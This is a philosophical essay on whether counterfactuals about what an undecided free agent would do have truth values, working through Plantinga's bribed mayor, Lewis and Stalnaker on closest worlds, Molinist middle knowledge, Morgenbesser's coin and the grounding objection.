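# Whether there is an answer to what an undecided agent would do

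## The question and the ways a response can be unsettled

People often ask what someone would do in a situation that has never come up. Historians ask it about dead presidents, and almost everyone has asked it about themselves. Often the person has not decided, or has never had occasion to. Theologians were already arguing in the 1580s about whether such questions have true answers. The same problem arises in decision theory and game theory, where one player's best move can depend on what another player would do.

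A much-used example comes from Plantinga's *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1977). Curley Smith, the mayor of Boston, opposes a new freeway that would destroy the Old North Church. L. B. Smedes, the director of highways, offers him $35,000 to drop his opposition, and Curley accepts. Smedes later wonders whether Curley would have accepted $20,000. Smedes never made that offer, and Curley never considered it. Is there an answer to Smedes's question?

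The sums vary from text to text, and the differences matter. Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, discusses a version in which Curley has taken $35,000 and the question is whether he would still have sold out for $36,000. Adams agrees that he would, since Curley did accept a bribe and another thousand dollars would not have put him off. Guleserian (2008), in *Ontological Determination and the Grounding Objection to Counterfactuals of Freedom*, quotes a later text of Plantinga's in which $35,000 is itself the bribe that nobody offered. The $20,000 version is the most relevant here, because Curley's taking $35,000 is much weaker evidence that he would have accepted $20,000, which he might have found insulting.

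### Counterfactuals and closest worlds

"If Smedes had offered $20,000, Curley would have taken it" is a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if C were the case, A would be the case". Here C will usually be a situation and A somebody's response to it. Despite the name, C need not be false. Plantinga's second example is about whether a man called Maurice will choose freeze-dried oatmeal at a breakfast he has not yet eaten, and that situation does arise. Guleserian argues that the situation and the act together are then enough to make the conditional true, so the difficulty is mostly with situations that never arise, such as an offer that is never made.

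A counterfactual also differs from the kind of "if" sentence a detective uses to work out what happened. *Counterfactuals* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a familiar pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" implies that a second gunman was ready to shoot, and as far as anyone knows it is false. Smedes already knows what happened, so his question is of the second kind.

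Philosophers most often evaluate counterfactuals using an approach that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how close they are to the actual world. Lewis took closeness to mean similarity. "If C were the case, A would be the case" is true when A holds in all of the closest worlds where C holds. Lewis did not want to assume that there are always closest worlds, since there might be an endless series, each a little closer than the last. His own rule therefore requires that some world with both C and A be closer than any world with C but without A. If C is impossible, the counterfactual counts as true by default.

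Because only the closest worlds count, adding a detail to C can reverse the answer. Perhaps Curley would have taken $20,000 if Smedes had offered it, but would have refused if Smedes had offered it with a reporter in the room. These statements are consistent because the first concerns only the closest worlds where Smedes makes the offer, and the worlds with a reporter in the room are further off.

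We have to decide which facts stay the same in these other worlds. Plantinga asks whether Paul, a hunter who refused $500 for his pet aardvark, would have sold it for $700. The imagined situation includes the $700 offer, Paul's freedom to accept or refuse, and the going rate for aardvarks, and everything else is as close as possible to how it was, except that neither his accepting nor his refusing is included. Context also decides part of what we keep. In W. V. Quine's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Caesar is in command in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we are talking about his brutality, or catapults if we are talking about his weapons. Some questions about what a person would do look open only because the asker hasn't said which facts to keep, such as whether the $20,000 was an opening bid or all that Smedes had. Specifying those facts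 settles what is being asked. The interesting cases are those where the answer still seems to be missing, however specific we make the situation.

Curley's case may be one where the closest worlds tie. Two worlds could match in every respect up to the moment of decision, with Curley taking the $20,000 in one and refusing it in the other. Pruss (2002), in *The Subjunctive Conditional Law of Excluded Middle*, finds it plausible that if nothing beforehand determines Curley's choice, these worlds are exactly equally close to ours. On Lewis's rule it is then false that Curley would have taken the money, and also false that he would have refused it. Lewis's rule therefore doesn't guarantee conditional excluded middle, the principle that one of the two must always be true. Plantinga avoids the tie by counting the truth of counterfactuals themselves towards closeness, so that if Curley would in fact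 have accepted, a world where he accepts is closer for that reason. This is consistent, but we have to know the answer before we can rank the worlds. Adams makes a similar complaint about the whole approach, that it restates old attempts at an answer and adds none of its own. Closest worlds are useful for saying precisely what Smedes wants to know, but they don't give him the answer.

### An agent's response and an act's results

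The subject here is only statements about how an agent would respond, such as "if Smedes offered $20,000, Curley would take it". These are easy to confuse with statements about what would result from the agent's act, such as "if Curley took the $20,000, the church would come down".

An agent weighing its options uses statements of the form "If I did x, y would happen", which Adams calls deliberative conditionals. He notes that anyone who relies on one while deciding must think its truth does not depend on which option they choose. Causal decision theory, one of the main accounts of rational choice, relies on these conditionals because it tells the agent to pick the act that would most likely bring about good outcomes.

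However, the result of one person's choice is often another person's response. Adams uses a case from the first book of Samuel. David is in the town of Keilah, hears that Saul means to besiege it, and asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townsmen will hand David over. God answers yes to both. David leaves, so there is no siege and nobody betrays him. God's answers told David what would follow if he stayed. They were also statements about how Saul and the men of Keilah would act in a situation that never arose. Smedes is in David's position before he names a price, and so is anyone playing a game against an opponent.

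### Four ways for a response to be unsettled

Most questions about what someone would do are easy to answer. In Adams's example, nobody normally doubts that a butcher would have sold you a pound of ground beef if you had asked for it and he had it. His habits and wishes all favor selling it, and he has no motive to refuse. In this report, a response is *unsettled* when nothing in the agent has yet fixed it, or when only deliberation the agent has not done would fix it. This can happen in at least four ways. The grouping does not come from any of the authors named here, and is meant to keep an argument about one kind of case from being mistaken for an argument about another.

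First, the past and the laws of nature may leave the response open, as Plantinga intends in Curley's case. Adams calls an act "free" if nothing logically or causally determines its agent to do it. If Curley is free in this sense, he could either accept or refuse the offer, given exactly the same Boston up to the moment it is made. A *counterfactual of freedom* is a counterfactual about what a particular agent would freely do, in this sense.

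A response can also be fully determined before anyone has worked it out. Suppose a client with complicated affairs asks an accountant what she would advise if he moved abroad. Her training and rules of thumb determine every detail of the advice, and chance plays no part. But she hasn't worked it out yet, so she has no thought like "tell him to sell the house first" in her head. The only way to get the advice is for her or someone else to go through the reasoning.

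Other responses depend on whether anyone asks the agent, or tells the agent what to expect. A woman in a restaurant will order the fish if left to herself, but when her friend remarks that she always orders the fish, she orders the lamb. Sitting down to dinner is a different situation from sitting down to dinner and hearing a forecast, and, as with Curley's reporter, the question of what she would do can have opposite answers in the two. The difficulty is for someone who wants to tell her the answer, while an onlooker who keeps quiet may have none.

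Finally, the preferences that would decide the matter may not exist yet. Someone might ask a woman of twenty whether, at sixty-five, she would give up her house to live near her grandchildren. She has neither yet. She can say what appeals to her now, but the attachments that would settle her choice would come from the next forty-five years, which could go in many ways. It is not obvious which of these possible courses of her life count as closest to the actual world, or whether the question picks out any in particular.

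A case can belong to more than one of these groups. Curley's choice may be causally open and also depend on whether he hears that Smedes has bet on it. If the laws of nature determine everything, they also determine how the young woman's affections would develop, given a full enough account of her next forty-five years. Her answer would still be unsettled in the sense used here, because what fixes it is mostly outside her.

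### No fact, an unknown fact and an unusable one

A speaker can honestly say "I don't know what I would do" in all of these cases, and the statement can cover three different claims. There may be no fact about what the speaker would do. There may be a fact that the speaker doesn't know. Or there may be a fact, even one that somebody else knows, that doesn't help the speaker decide.

Plantinga treats Maurice's oatmeal as a matter of ignorance. We may not know whether Maurice would take it, he writes, and Maurice may not know either, but presumably God does. Adams's position on Saul is of the other sort. He doubts that "Saul would besiege the city" was ever true, and he doubts just as much that "Saul would not besiege the city" was true, because he can find nothing in the world that would make either of them so. (Later writers call this missing thing the *grounding* of the statement.)

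The difference shows up when we imagine a better-informed observer. The Jesuit theologian Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible creature would freely do. He explained this by the perfection of God's intellect, which he thought could know with certainty what is in itself uncertain. His fellow Jesuit Francisco Suárez agreed that God has this knowledge but thought the explanation absurd. To comprehend a thing is already to understand everything about it that can be understood, and no intellect can get more out of it. Suárez seems clearly right, and his point applies to any observer. A longer acquaintance with Curley or a very good scan of his brain might in principle get us closer to the fact about what he would have done, but only if there is one. Evidence that people forecast their own behaviour badly also does not show that there was nothing to forecast, since a forecast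 can be counted as wrong only by comparing it with something.

The accountant's advice is a clear case of an unknown fact, at least if a determined outcome counts as a fact before anyone has computed it. The $36,000 bribe illustrates a fact that an agent cannot use. Adams accepts that Curley would have taken it, but thinks this is true partly because Curley took the $35,000. It was therefore not settled until Curley took the real bribe, and Adams concludes that even God could not have consulted it beforehand in deciding how to arrange matters. Curley, too, must have been unable to use it as guidance while he was deciding whether to accept $35,000, since its truth depended on that decision. The woman in the restaurant is a different case, because a correct forecast of her order exists but would stop being correct if she heard it.

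### Dispositions, and what a situation can do to them

The answer to Smedes's question might lie in Curley's present make-up, which someone could in principle examine. Philosophers call a standing tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain situation a *disposition*. The fragility of a wine glass is one, and so is a short temper. Almost everyone once accepted the *simple conditional analysis* of dispositions, which says that a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s exactly when it would give r if s happened to it. If this analysis were right, asking what Curley would do for $20,000 would be the same as asking what he is disposed to do for $20,000. And if he had no disposition either way, there would be no truth either way about what he would do.

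But Lewis (1997) maintains in *Finkish Dispositions* that the simple analysis is false, and he credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, attached to an electric wire. On one setting, the wire is live, but the machine cuts the current the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it, but it would not conduct if one did. Lewis calls a disposition *finkish* when the thing that should trigger it makes it go away. On the other setting, the wire is dead, but the machine makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire then has no disposition to conduct, yet current would flow if a conductor touched it. According to *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the simple analysis is now widely rejected, though it still has a few defenders.

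Some deliberation seems to work like the electro-fink. Lewis explains that a disposition can vanish before it acts because many dispositions take time to operate. The stimulus starts a process, such as a build-up of charge or of vexation, and if the disposition disappears partway through, the process never finishes. Deliberation takes time too. Suppose Curley is currently inclined to take any money that comes along. Smedes offers him $20,000, and as Curley thinks about it, he realises what the figure implies about his standing in the city. He loses the inclination before he answers. Two counterfactuals are then true: if Smedes made the offer and Curley kept his present inclination, he would accept; and if Smedes made the offer, Curley would not keep his present inclination. Anyone who answers "what would you do?" by consulting how they feel now may report the first when they need the second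 to answer the question.

The comparison fits less well in one respect, because the electro-fink is a separate machine, whereas Curley's second thoughts are his own. Lewis considers an opponent who claims that a finkish thing really has a compound disposition, in which one tendency is nested inside a second tendency to lose the first. Lewis rejects this, but his decisive reply uses a case of outside interference, in which a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a protective spell as soon as anything hits it. The glass is exactly like the others from its production line, so it is as fragile as they are, and the protection isn't part of it. That reply isn't available for a man who changes his own mind. One can fairly say that Curley was disposed all along to reconsider and refuse, and that his leaning was only the part of the disposition that showed.

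An undecided person usually has no real leaning, so the better comparison is with the dead wire that the machine makes live when someone touches it. The offer sets Curley thinking, and his thinking produces a disposition that acts at once. So even if he has no disposition either way beforehand, it doesn't follow that there is no truth about what he would do. With the wire, though, we know there is a truth because we know what the machine does. If Curley's present state already determines the result of his deliberation, as in the accountant's case, then his deliberation can play the machine's role. But if his deliberation is open in Adams's sense, there is no such mechanism, and the wire example gives no reason to think that either counterfactual is true.

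There are four main views about what to say to Smedes. The first is that exactly one of "Curley would have taken the $20,000" and "Curley would have refused it" is true, whether or not anyone can find out which. The second is that neither is true if the choice was open. The third is that Smedes should settle for a probability that Curley would have taken the money. The fourth is that the answer is whatever Curley's decision procedure would return for a $20,000 offer, even if he has never run it.

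## The view that there is always a fact about what the agent would do

On this view, Smedes's question has a yes-or-no answer even if nothing about the situation in Boston determined how Curley would respond. Theologians developed the view in the most detail because they needed such answers to exist.

### Middle knowledge

In the 1580s the Jesuits and the Dominicans disagreed about how God could govern history if people act freely. The Dominicans, as Adams reads them, held that God causes what people do. The Jesuits thought this would destroy freedom. Molina proposed that God arranges people's circumstances, knowing what each person would freely do in them. Adams (1991) remarks in *An Anti-Molinist Argument* that anyone with this knowledge could probably become emperor of the world without being omnipotent.

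The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains that Molina placed this knowledge between two older categories. God's *natural knowledge* covers whatever could not have been otherwise, such as that one and one make two. God's *free knowledge* covers whatever depends on God's own decisions, such as that Curley exists. "If Smedes offered $20,000, Curley would take it" fits neither category. It can't be a necessary truth, because then the offer would force Curley to accept. God can't decide its truth either, because then Curley's response would be God's doing. Molina therefore called God's knowledge of such truths *middle knowledge*, and philosophers who believe in it are now called Molinists. Middle knowledge comes before God's decision about what to create in the order of explanation, but not necessarily in time. God consults these truths in making that decision, so they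 can't depend on it.

The story of David at Keilah was the Jesuits' favorite proof text. Since David left, God's answers about Saul and the townsmen would have been false as plain predictions, so the Jesuits concluded that God was reporting what Saul and the townsmen would freely have done if David had stayed. But the story is weaker evidence than they thought. David asked his questions through an ephod, an instrument of divination that apparently answered only yes or no. Adams points out that a prudent man would have had reason enough to leave if he knew only that Saul would probably besiege the city, and a device limited to two answers would presumably have given "yes" for "very probably".

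Suárez had the boldest account of what God knows here. He thought that every possible agent has, for each situation and act, either the property of being someone who would freely do the act there or the property of being someone who would freely refrain. Nothing else inside or outside the agent explains which. Adams replies that he has no conception of such a property, though he admits that it is hard to refute someone who claims to have one. (His complaint that nothing makes these counterfactuals true is the grounding objection, which is the main argument for the rival view that there is no fact.)

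Plantinga arrived at much the same theory in the 1970s, without using Molina's name for it. He was answering the argument that a good God would have created only people who always freely do right. He suggested that perhaps every possible free creature would do some wrong no matter how God arranged things, in which case God could not have had free creatures without some wrongdoing. Plantinga claimed only that this is possible. Adams thinks Suárez would have denied it, since Suárez believed that God could always find some inducement to which a person would freely respond well. They disagree about what the facts are, but both assume that there is a fact for every creature and situation, and that God has to work with it.

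### "Either he would have or he wouldn't have"

That explains why someone might want there to be such facts. The simplest argument that they exist needs no theology:

1. For any situation and any act, either the agent would do the act in that situation or the agent would not do it.
2. Smedes's offering $20,000 is a situation, and Curley's taking the money is an act.
3. So either Curley would have taken the money or he would not have.

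The opening premise, which Suárez relied on, is conditional excluded middle. It doesn't follow from the ordinary law that every statement is either true or not true, so it needs its own defense. Suárez's Dominican opponent Diego Alvarez noticed that contradicting a conditional requires denying the whole of it, which is different from denying its second half. The premise sounds like a truism because, if Smedes says that Curley would have taken the money, a colleague who disagrees will normally say "No, he wouldn't have." But the colleague can also disagree by saying that Curley might have taken the money and might not have.

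Stalnaker's theory of conditionals supports this view. Lewis's rule uses all the closest worlds where C holds, but Stalnaker's uses a *selection function*, which takes a situation and a starting world and returns exactly one world. If *f*(C, *w*) is the world it returns for C and *w*, then "If C were the case, A would be the case" is true at *w* exactly when A is true at *f*(C, *w*). If C already holds at *w*, the function returns *w* itself. When C is Smedes's offer, the function returns one world, and in that world Curley either takes the money or doesn't, so one of the two counterfactuals has to be true.

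There may not always be a single world to return. Lewis's example concerns the composers Verdi, who was Italian, and Bizet, who was French. If they had been compatriots, both could have been Italian or both could have been French, and neither possibility seems closer to how things actually are. Lewis concludes that "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are both false.

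Stalnaker answered that our use of the sentence does not determine a single selection function. Some acceptable functions return a world with two Italians, and others return a world with two Frenchmen. He then applied *supervaluation*, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable function, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. "Bizet would have been Italian" is therefore indeterminate, but "either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not have been" is true, because it holds on every acceptable function.

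This rescues conditional excluded middle, but it doesn't give the Molinist what he wants. Suppose the worlds where Curley takes the $20,000 tie with those where he refuses it, as Pruss finds plausible. Then it is true that he either would or would not have taken it, but neither half of that statement is true by itself. Someone who knew every truth could tell Smedes only that Curley would have done one or the other. To get an answer, the Molinist has to add that there is exactly one correct selection in Curley's case, which conditional excluded middle gives no reason to believe.

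The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two Molinist replies to the composers example. The first is that the tie may only reflect our ignorance of the actual world or of how to measure similarity. That could be right about Verdi and Bizet, but it is less promising for Curley, because the tied worlds match ours in every respect up to the moment of decision, and learning more about Boston would add the same facts to both. The second reply is that the composers could have become compatriots in two ways, whereas only one thing varies in a choice, so the Molinist needs only *bivalence*, the principle that every statement is true or false. But Lewis's verdict is consistent with bivalence, since he counts both counterfactuals as false. And the one thing that varies in Curley's case is whether he takes the money, which is where the tied worlds differ.

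### Hindsight

We seem to be on firmer ground when the situation has actually come about. Suppose somebody asks what Smith would have done if he had been offered a bribe in Chicago at three o'clock on December 5. You happen to know that someone did offer him one then and there, and that he took it. According to Merricks (2011), in *Truth and Molinism*, you should answer that you know what Smith would have done, because it is what he did. An argument for the general view might go on from there:

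1. If an agent is in a situation and freely does an act, it is true that the agent would do that act in that situation.
2. If this is true afterwards, it was already true beforehand.
3. An agent could have faced any of the situations that never came up, and if one had come up, there would have been a truth of this kind about it.
4. So there is a truth about what the agent would do in every situation, including those that never come up.

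Merricks defends only the opening premise, which he calls *restricted centering*. Full centering, which follows from both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's, counts a counterfactual as true whenever both of its parts are true. Suppose a bird flew over London and a tree died in Merricks's yard. Full centering then has the odd result that if a bird were to fly over London, a tree would die in his yard. Merricks's version covers only free acts, and only counterfactuals whose first part states the circumstances in which the agent acts. He admits he has no formula for telling when the first part does state them. Even so, the premise seems right, and many people who reject Molinism can accept it.

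The inference that a statement true after the act was also true before it can also be defended, at least by anyone who thinks that a statement about tomorrow can be true today because of what will happen tomorrow. But such a truth depends on the act. Adams grants that "if Smedes offered the money, Curley would take it" may be true when Smedes does offer it and Curley does take it. He objects, as he does with the $36,000 bribe, that its truth then comes too late in the order of explanation for God to consult it.

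The argument fails for situations that never come up. If Smedes had offered $20,000, Curley would have responded in some way, and one of the two counterfactuals would then have been true. It doesn't follow that one of them is actually true. That inference goes from "it would have been the case that this or that is true" to "either this would have been true or that would have been", and it is valid only if conditional excluded middle holds. So hindsight adds nothing to the previous argument when nobody ever faced the choice.

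Some Molinists defend this view by comparing it with claims about the future. They argue that if statements about tomorrow's free choices can be true today, when nothing yet exists for them to correspond to, then statements about choices that never take place could also be true. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, argues that Richard Otte's version of this defense overlooks significant differences between the two cases. One clear difference is that tomorrow's choice will eventually take place and either match the statement or not, whereas Saul's siege of Keilah will never take place.

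### Morgenbesser's coin

Sometimes we speak confidently about how a chance event would have turned out. The standard example comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, and Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* describes a careful version of it. When someone presses a button, a machine fires a single photon at two slits. If the photon goes left, a coin lands heads, and if it goes right, the coin lands tails. Nothing in the earlier state of the world determines which way it goes. Lucky bets on tails, and his bet has no influence on Susan or the machine. Susan then presses the button, and the coin lands heads. Nearly everyone agrees that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won.

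This seems to be just what the Molinist needs, a definite truth about an undetermined event in circumstances that never arose. Loewenstein sets out Arif Ahmed's argument for it. Lucky's bet was causally irrelevant to the toss. If something is causally irrelevant to an event, the event would still have happened without it. So the coin would still have landed heads.

Much everyday thinking relies on this pattern. In *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, Goodsell (2021) gives the example of a rival who wins a random lottery at odds of a million to one, when you could have scratched your nose a moment earlier. If the coin might have fallen differently had Lucky changed his bet, then the lottery might have gone differently had you scratched your nose, and your rival would almost certainly have lost. But nobody believes that scratching your nose would have made him likely to lose.

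Loewenstein nevertheless doubts that Lucky would have won. To evaluate the counterfactual, we can go back to just before he bets, make the smallest change that gets him to bet on heads, and let events run forward again. The coin would land heads again if the world were deterministic, but in this world the photon could go either way, even though nothing Lucky did would have affected it. She suspects ordinary experience misleads us. A basketball shot that was 99.9% likely to go in would almost certainly still have gone in if some irrelevant detail had been different, so we get used to assuming that irrelevant details don't change outcomes.

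Goodsell reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The example involves infinitely many random coins, all isolated from one another, that all happen to land heads. A result is *mixed* if infinitely many coins land heads and infinitely many land tails. By Morgenbesser's reasoning, if all the coins but one had given a mixed result, the remaining coin would still have landed heads. But adding or removing one coin can't change whether an infinite collection is mixed. "The other coins gave a mixed result" and "all the coins gave a mixed result" are therefore true in exactly the same worlds, so they must have the same counterfactual consequences on both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's. It follows that if the whole collection had given a mixed result, this coin would have landed heads. The same argument applies to every other coin. So if the result had been mixed, every coin would have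 landed heads, which is absurd because a mixed result includes infinitely many tails. A few philosophers would avoid this conclusion by denying that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences. Goodsell keeps that principle and rejects Morgenbesser's judgment.

Even if Morgenbesser was right, his case doesn't apply to the choice that Curley never faced. We are confident about Lucky's bet because the coin was actually tossed, and we carry the known result over into the imagined situation. The $20,000 offer has no such result. It is closer to Loewenstein's contrasting example, "If Lucky had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads." Susan actually tossed the coin, and Loewenstein expects everyone to agree that the statement is false, since a different toss could have gone either way. A Molinist can consistently reply that "could have gone either way" only expresses our ignorance of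 which way it would have gone, but Lucky's bet doesn't support that reply.

Morgenbesser's reasoning does cover some statements about Curley. Curley took the $35,000, and he would still have taken it if a tram across town had been late. The $36,000 bribe that Adams discusses is a similar case.

We do seem to go further in ordinary speech when we say that the butcher would certainly have sold us ground beef if we had asked for it. Suárez appealed to this kind of confidence. Adams sees three ways to understand it. The butcher might only very probably have sold us the meat, and we ignore the tiny chance that he would have refused. His character might have determined him to sell it, in which case he wouldn't have been free in the relevant sense. Or his character might have made the sale certain without determining it. Only the third reading would help the Molinist, but Adams can't see how his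 character could make the sale certain without causally determining it. He isn't altogether happy with the other two readings either. Someone who is really undecided, moreover, has no settled habits like the butcher's for the Molinist to appeal to.

### Whether such facts would leave the agent a choice

Molinists want these facts to be compatible with freedom. Their critics argue that an agent about whom there were such facts could never have done anything else. William Hasker's version, which both Merricks and Adams reconstruct, concerns a student called Elizabeth. A committee offers her a research grant, and we assume that she freely accepts it. We also assume that "if the committee offered Elizabeth the grant, she would accept" is true. Hasker then argues:

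1. This counterfactual would have been true even if the committee had never made the offer.
2. So Elizabeth does not make it true by accepting.
3. Accepting is the only way she could make it true. Since her case is typical, agents never make counterfactuals about their own free acts true.
4. If Elizabeth refused the offer, then "if the committee offered Elizabeth the grant, she would refuse" would have to be true.
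5. If someone has the power to bring about one thing, and that thing entails a second thing that is in fact false, then she also has the power to bring about the second.
6. Elizabeth has no power to make it true that she would refuse. So she has no power to refuse, and she did not accept freely.

Merricks replies that Hasker's argument, if it works, threatens a much larger group than the Molinists. It begins from a free act and a true counterfactual about that act, and anyone who believes in free acts and accepts restricted centering is committed to both. He also thinks Hasker asserts, without argument, that "Elizabeth does not make it true". On Merricks's account, a person makes a statement true by causing whatever its truth depends on. Elizabeth causes it to be the case that she accepts in that situation, and thereby that she would accept in it. This seems a fair answer to Hasker's argument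 as it stands.

Adams recast the objection so that it relies on *explanatory priority* instead of on what agents bring about. One thing is explanatorily prior to another when it comes earlier in the order of explanation, whether or not it comes earlier in time.

1. According to Molinism, the truth of every counterfactual of freedom about us is prior to God's decision to create us.
2. God's decision is prior to our existence, and our existence is prior to our choices.
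3. If one thing is prior to a second, and the second is prior to a third, then the first is prior to the third.
4. So the truth of these counterfactuals is prior to our choices.
5. If someone acts freely in a situation, nothing prior to her choice is strictly inconsistent with her refraining in that situation.
6. "She would do it in that situation" is strictly inconsistent with her refraining in that situation.
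7. So if Molinism is true, nobody acts freely.

Adams considers the requirement on free action the most debatable part of his argument. Even people who think freedom is compatible with determinism can agree that a free choice must help explain why the agent didn't do something else. But his premise also requires that everything before the choice leave the alternative open. Molinists can't easily object that this is too strong, because they believe free choices are undetermined.

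Craig (1994), in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, makes two objections to the argument. First, he thinks that "prior" changes its meaning partway through, because our existence depends on God's decision as an effect depends on a cause, whereas the counterfactuals only give God a reason for deciding. Craig compares a couple who have children because they believe that any children of theirs would come to love God. The truth of that belief is prior to their decision, and the decision is prior to the children's existence, which is prior to the children's loving God. But Craig says he can't even understand the claim that the truth of the belief is prior to the children's loving God. Second, he rejects the requirement on free action as fatalistic. He argues that the agent has the power to refrain, and that if she did, the counterfactual would not have been true and God would never have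 known it.

Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, try to settle the dispute over the word "prior" with a causal diagram. Arrows run from each fact to the facts it influences and never form a loop. One fact is prior to another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second, so priority carries along a chain whether each link is a reason or a cause. Their example is Eve, whom the serpent tempts. For the Molinist, the counterfactuals influence God's decision to create, which influences Eve's situation, which influences what she does. The counterfactuals and the decision together also entail everything she does. Climenhaga and Rubio infer that these facts, along with anything that influences both them and her actions, fully explain her sin and whatever else she did that led up to it. They conclude that she did not sin freely. This is close to saying that the facts determine the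 act, although no physical cause has to be involved. Their account also makes Craig's couple less puzzling. If the truth about their children influenced the couple's decision, then it was part of what led to those children existing and loving God.

In these arguments, God uses the fact before the agent acts, and Smedes could do the same. Suppose an oracle truthfully tells Smedes that Curley would take $20,000, and he makes the offer for that reason. The fact about Curley then helps explain why Curley receives the offer, and together with the offer it entails that he accepts. This version of the argument would not apply to a fact that nobody consulted, but Adams's more general worry still would. If the fact that Curley would accept the offer if he received it would have held even if he never had, it is hard to see how accepting can be up to him once he receives it.

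Craig would answer that although Curley can't change what the oracle said, he can still refuse, and that if he did, the oracle would have told Smedes something different. Molinists call this *counterfactual power over the past*. The answer is convincing for an ordinary prediction. If someone correctly predicted yesterday what I would do today, that doesn't force me to do it, because my act is what makes the prediction true. But if Curley's accepting is likewise what makes the fact about him true, then his accepting helps to explain the fact, which helps to explain the offer, which helps to explain his accepting. Adams thinks such a loop is implausible but doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. Climenhaga and Rubio's diagrams rule it out from the start, and a Molinist could reject them for that reason. Without the loop, the Molinist has to say either that the fact depends on Curley's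 act, in which case it doesn't threaten his freedom but Smedes can't use it to decide what to offer, or that Smedes can use it, in which case it was settled without Curley's act.

The reply also assumes that Curley gets to choose. Smedes never offers the $20,000, so Curley never has a chance to exercise power over what he would have done. Lewis, whom Merricks quotes, concluded that if counterfactuals of this kind are true, they "just are true, and that's that." Merricks disagrees, saying that "Curley would have taken the money" would be true because Curley would have taken it, just as "there are no white ravens" is true because there are none. But even if Merricks is right, Curley did nothing to make it true.

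## The view that an open choice leaves no such fact

If Curley did nothing to make it true that he would have taken $20,000, then either something else made it true or it isn't true. Adams ruled out everything that might have made it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah, or that he would not have, and concluded that neither was true. On this view, Smedes's question has no answer if Curley would have been free to accept or refuse.

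### The grounding objection

Applied to Curley, the argument goes as follows:

1. A counterfactual is true only if something makes it true.
2. Only three things could make "Curley would have taken the $20,000" true: a necessary connection between the offer and his taking it, his character and intentions, or his actually taking it.
3. There is no necessary connection, because Curley would have been free to refuse.
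4. His character and intentions are not enough, because a free agent can act out of character or change his mind.
5. He never took $20,000, because nobody offered it to him.
6. So nothing makes the counterfactual true, and it is not true.

The same reasoning applies to "Curley would have refused", but not to the accountant, because her training and rules of thumb connect the client's question with her advice.

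Molinists agree that there is no necessary connection, since they also think free choices are undetermined. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them complain that the objection assumes only a causal connection could make such a counterfactual true, which would beg the question against undetermined choices. But Adams treats a causal connection as one of several things that might make it true.

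Character is a better candidate. We know that Curley takes bribes, because he took one. Adams answers that this supports only the weaker claim that Curley would *probably* have taken the $20,000. Suárez had already objected that "Saul would probably besiege the city" can only mean that "Saul would besiege the city" is probably true, so anyone who accepts the first is committed, if only tentatively, to the second. Adams replies that the first claim means that if David had stayed, Saul would definitely have had intentions and a character that made "Saul will besiege Keilah" probable. Read this way, the claim doesn't require any truth about what Saul would have done. The reply seems right, and without it Adams could not say even that Curley would probably have taken the money.

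The remaining candidate for making the counterfactual true is the act itself. But as with Saul's siege, the comparison with tomorrow's free choices fails, because no act of Curley's will ever match the counterfactual. Some Molinists therefore propose a substitute: if an event tomorrow can make a prediction true, an event in the closest world where Smedes makes the offer might make the counterfactual true.

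This helps only if one such world is closest, and Adams gives two reasons against using similarity to settle what Saul would have done. First, a world where Saul attacks may well fit his character better than one where he doesn't, but we firmly believe that people might act out of character. If a theory of similarity conflicted with that belief, we would have more reason to drop the theory than the belief. Second, overall similarity can give the wrong answer. If Saul had attacked, David might have died and the later history of Israel would have been different. The world most like ours is therefore probably one where David stays and Saul leaves him alone, but nobody would conclude from this that Saul would have left him alone.

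### Whether such truths need grounds

A Molinist can instead reject the demand that something make the counterfactual true. Plantinga doubts that every truth needs a ground. He adds, in a passage Guleserian quotes, that a ground is easy to find if we must have one. If what makes it true that I freely did something yesterday is just that I did it, then what makes the counterfactual true is just that Curley is such that he would have taken the bribe. But the two cases seem different, because someone could have watched what I did yesterday, while "Curley is such that he would have taken it" only restates the disputed counterfactual as a description of Curley.

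Guleserian nevertheless takes the suggestion seriously, because he thinks every truth does need a *truthmaker*, something in the world that guarantees and accounts for it, as Plato's having broad shoulders does for the truth of "Plato has broad shoulders". If there is a fact about Curley that he would take the bribe if someone offered it, then that fact and the offer together guarantee that he takes the money, so Guleserian concludes that he does not take it freely. A Molinist will answer, as with the arguments about priority, that the fact about Curley depends on what he would do and not the other way round.

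Another difficulty is that God is supposed to consult the fact before creating anyone, when there is no Curley to have the property. Some Molinists therefore locate the fact in God's idea of Curley. Adams had considered a version of this view and thought it might compromise Curley's freedom, because what Curley would do would then depend on a feature of God's idea rather than a feature of Curley.

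Merricks gives the most careful reply. He agrees that truth depends on how the world is but denies that each truth needs a truthmaker, and he argues that the critics don't insist on one elsewhere. "If someone struck this glass, it would shatter" can be true only if no sorcerer like Lewis's is waiting to protect the glass, but neither the glass's fragility nor its microscopic structure guarantees that there is no sorcerer. So nothing we would naturally point to guarantees that the glass would shatter, yet we don't hesitate to say that it would. Merricks concludes that demanding a truthmaker for Curley's counterfactual is a double standard.

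This is a good objection to the opening premise as Adams's critics usually understand it, but a weaker premise is enough. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a description of the glass, the laws and everything else that exists, with the statement that there is nothing more, settles whether the glass would shatter. A description of the same kind would still leave room for disagreement about Curley. On the Molinist view, two Bostons could match in everything that ever exists or happens in them and differ only in whether Curley would have taken $20,000. Someone can reject that possibility without believing in truthmakers, by holding that what people would do can't vary unless something else varies too.

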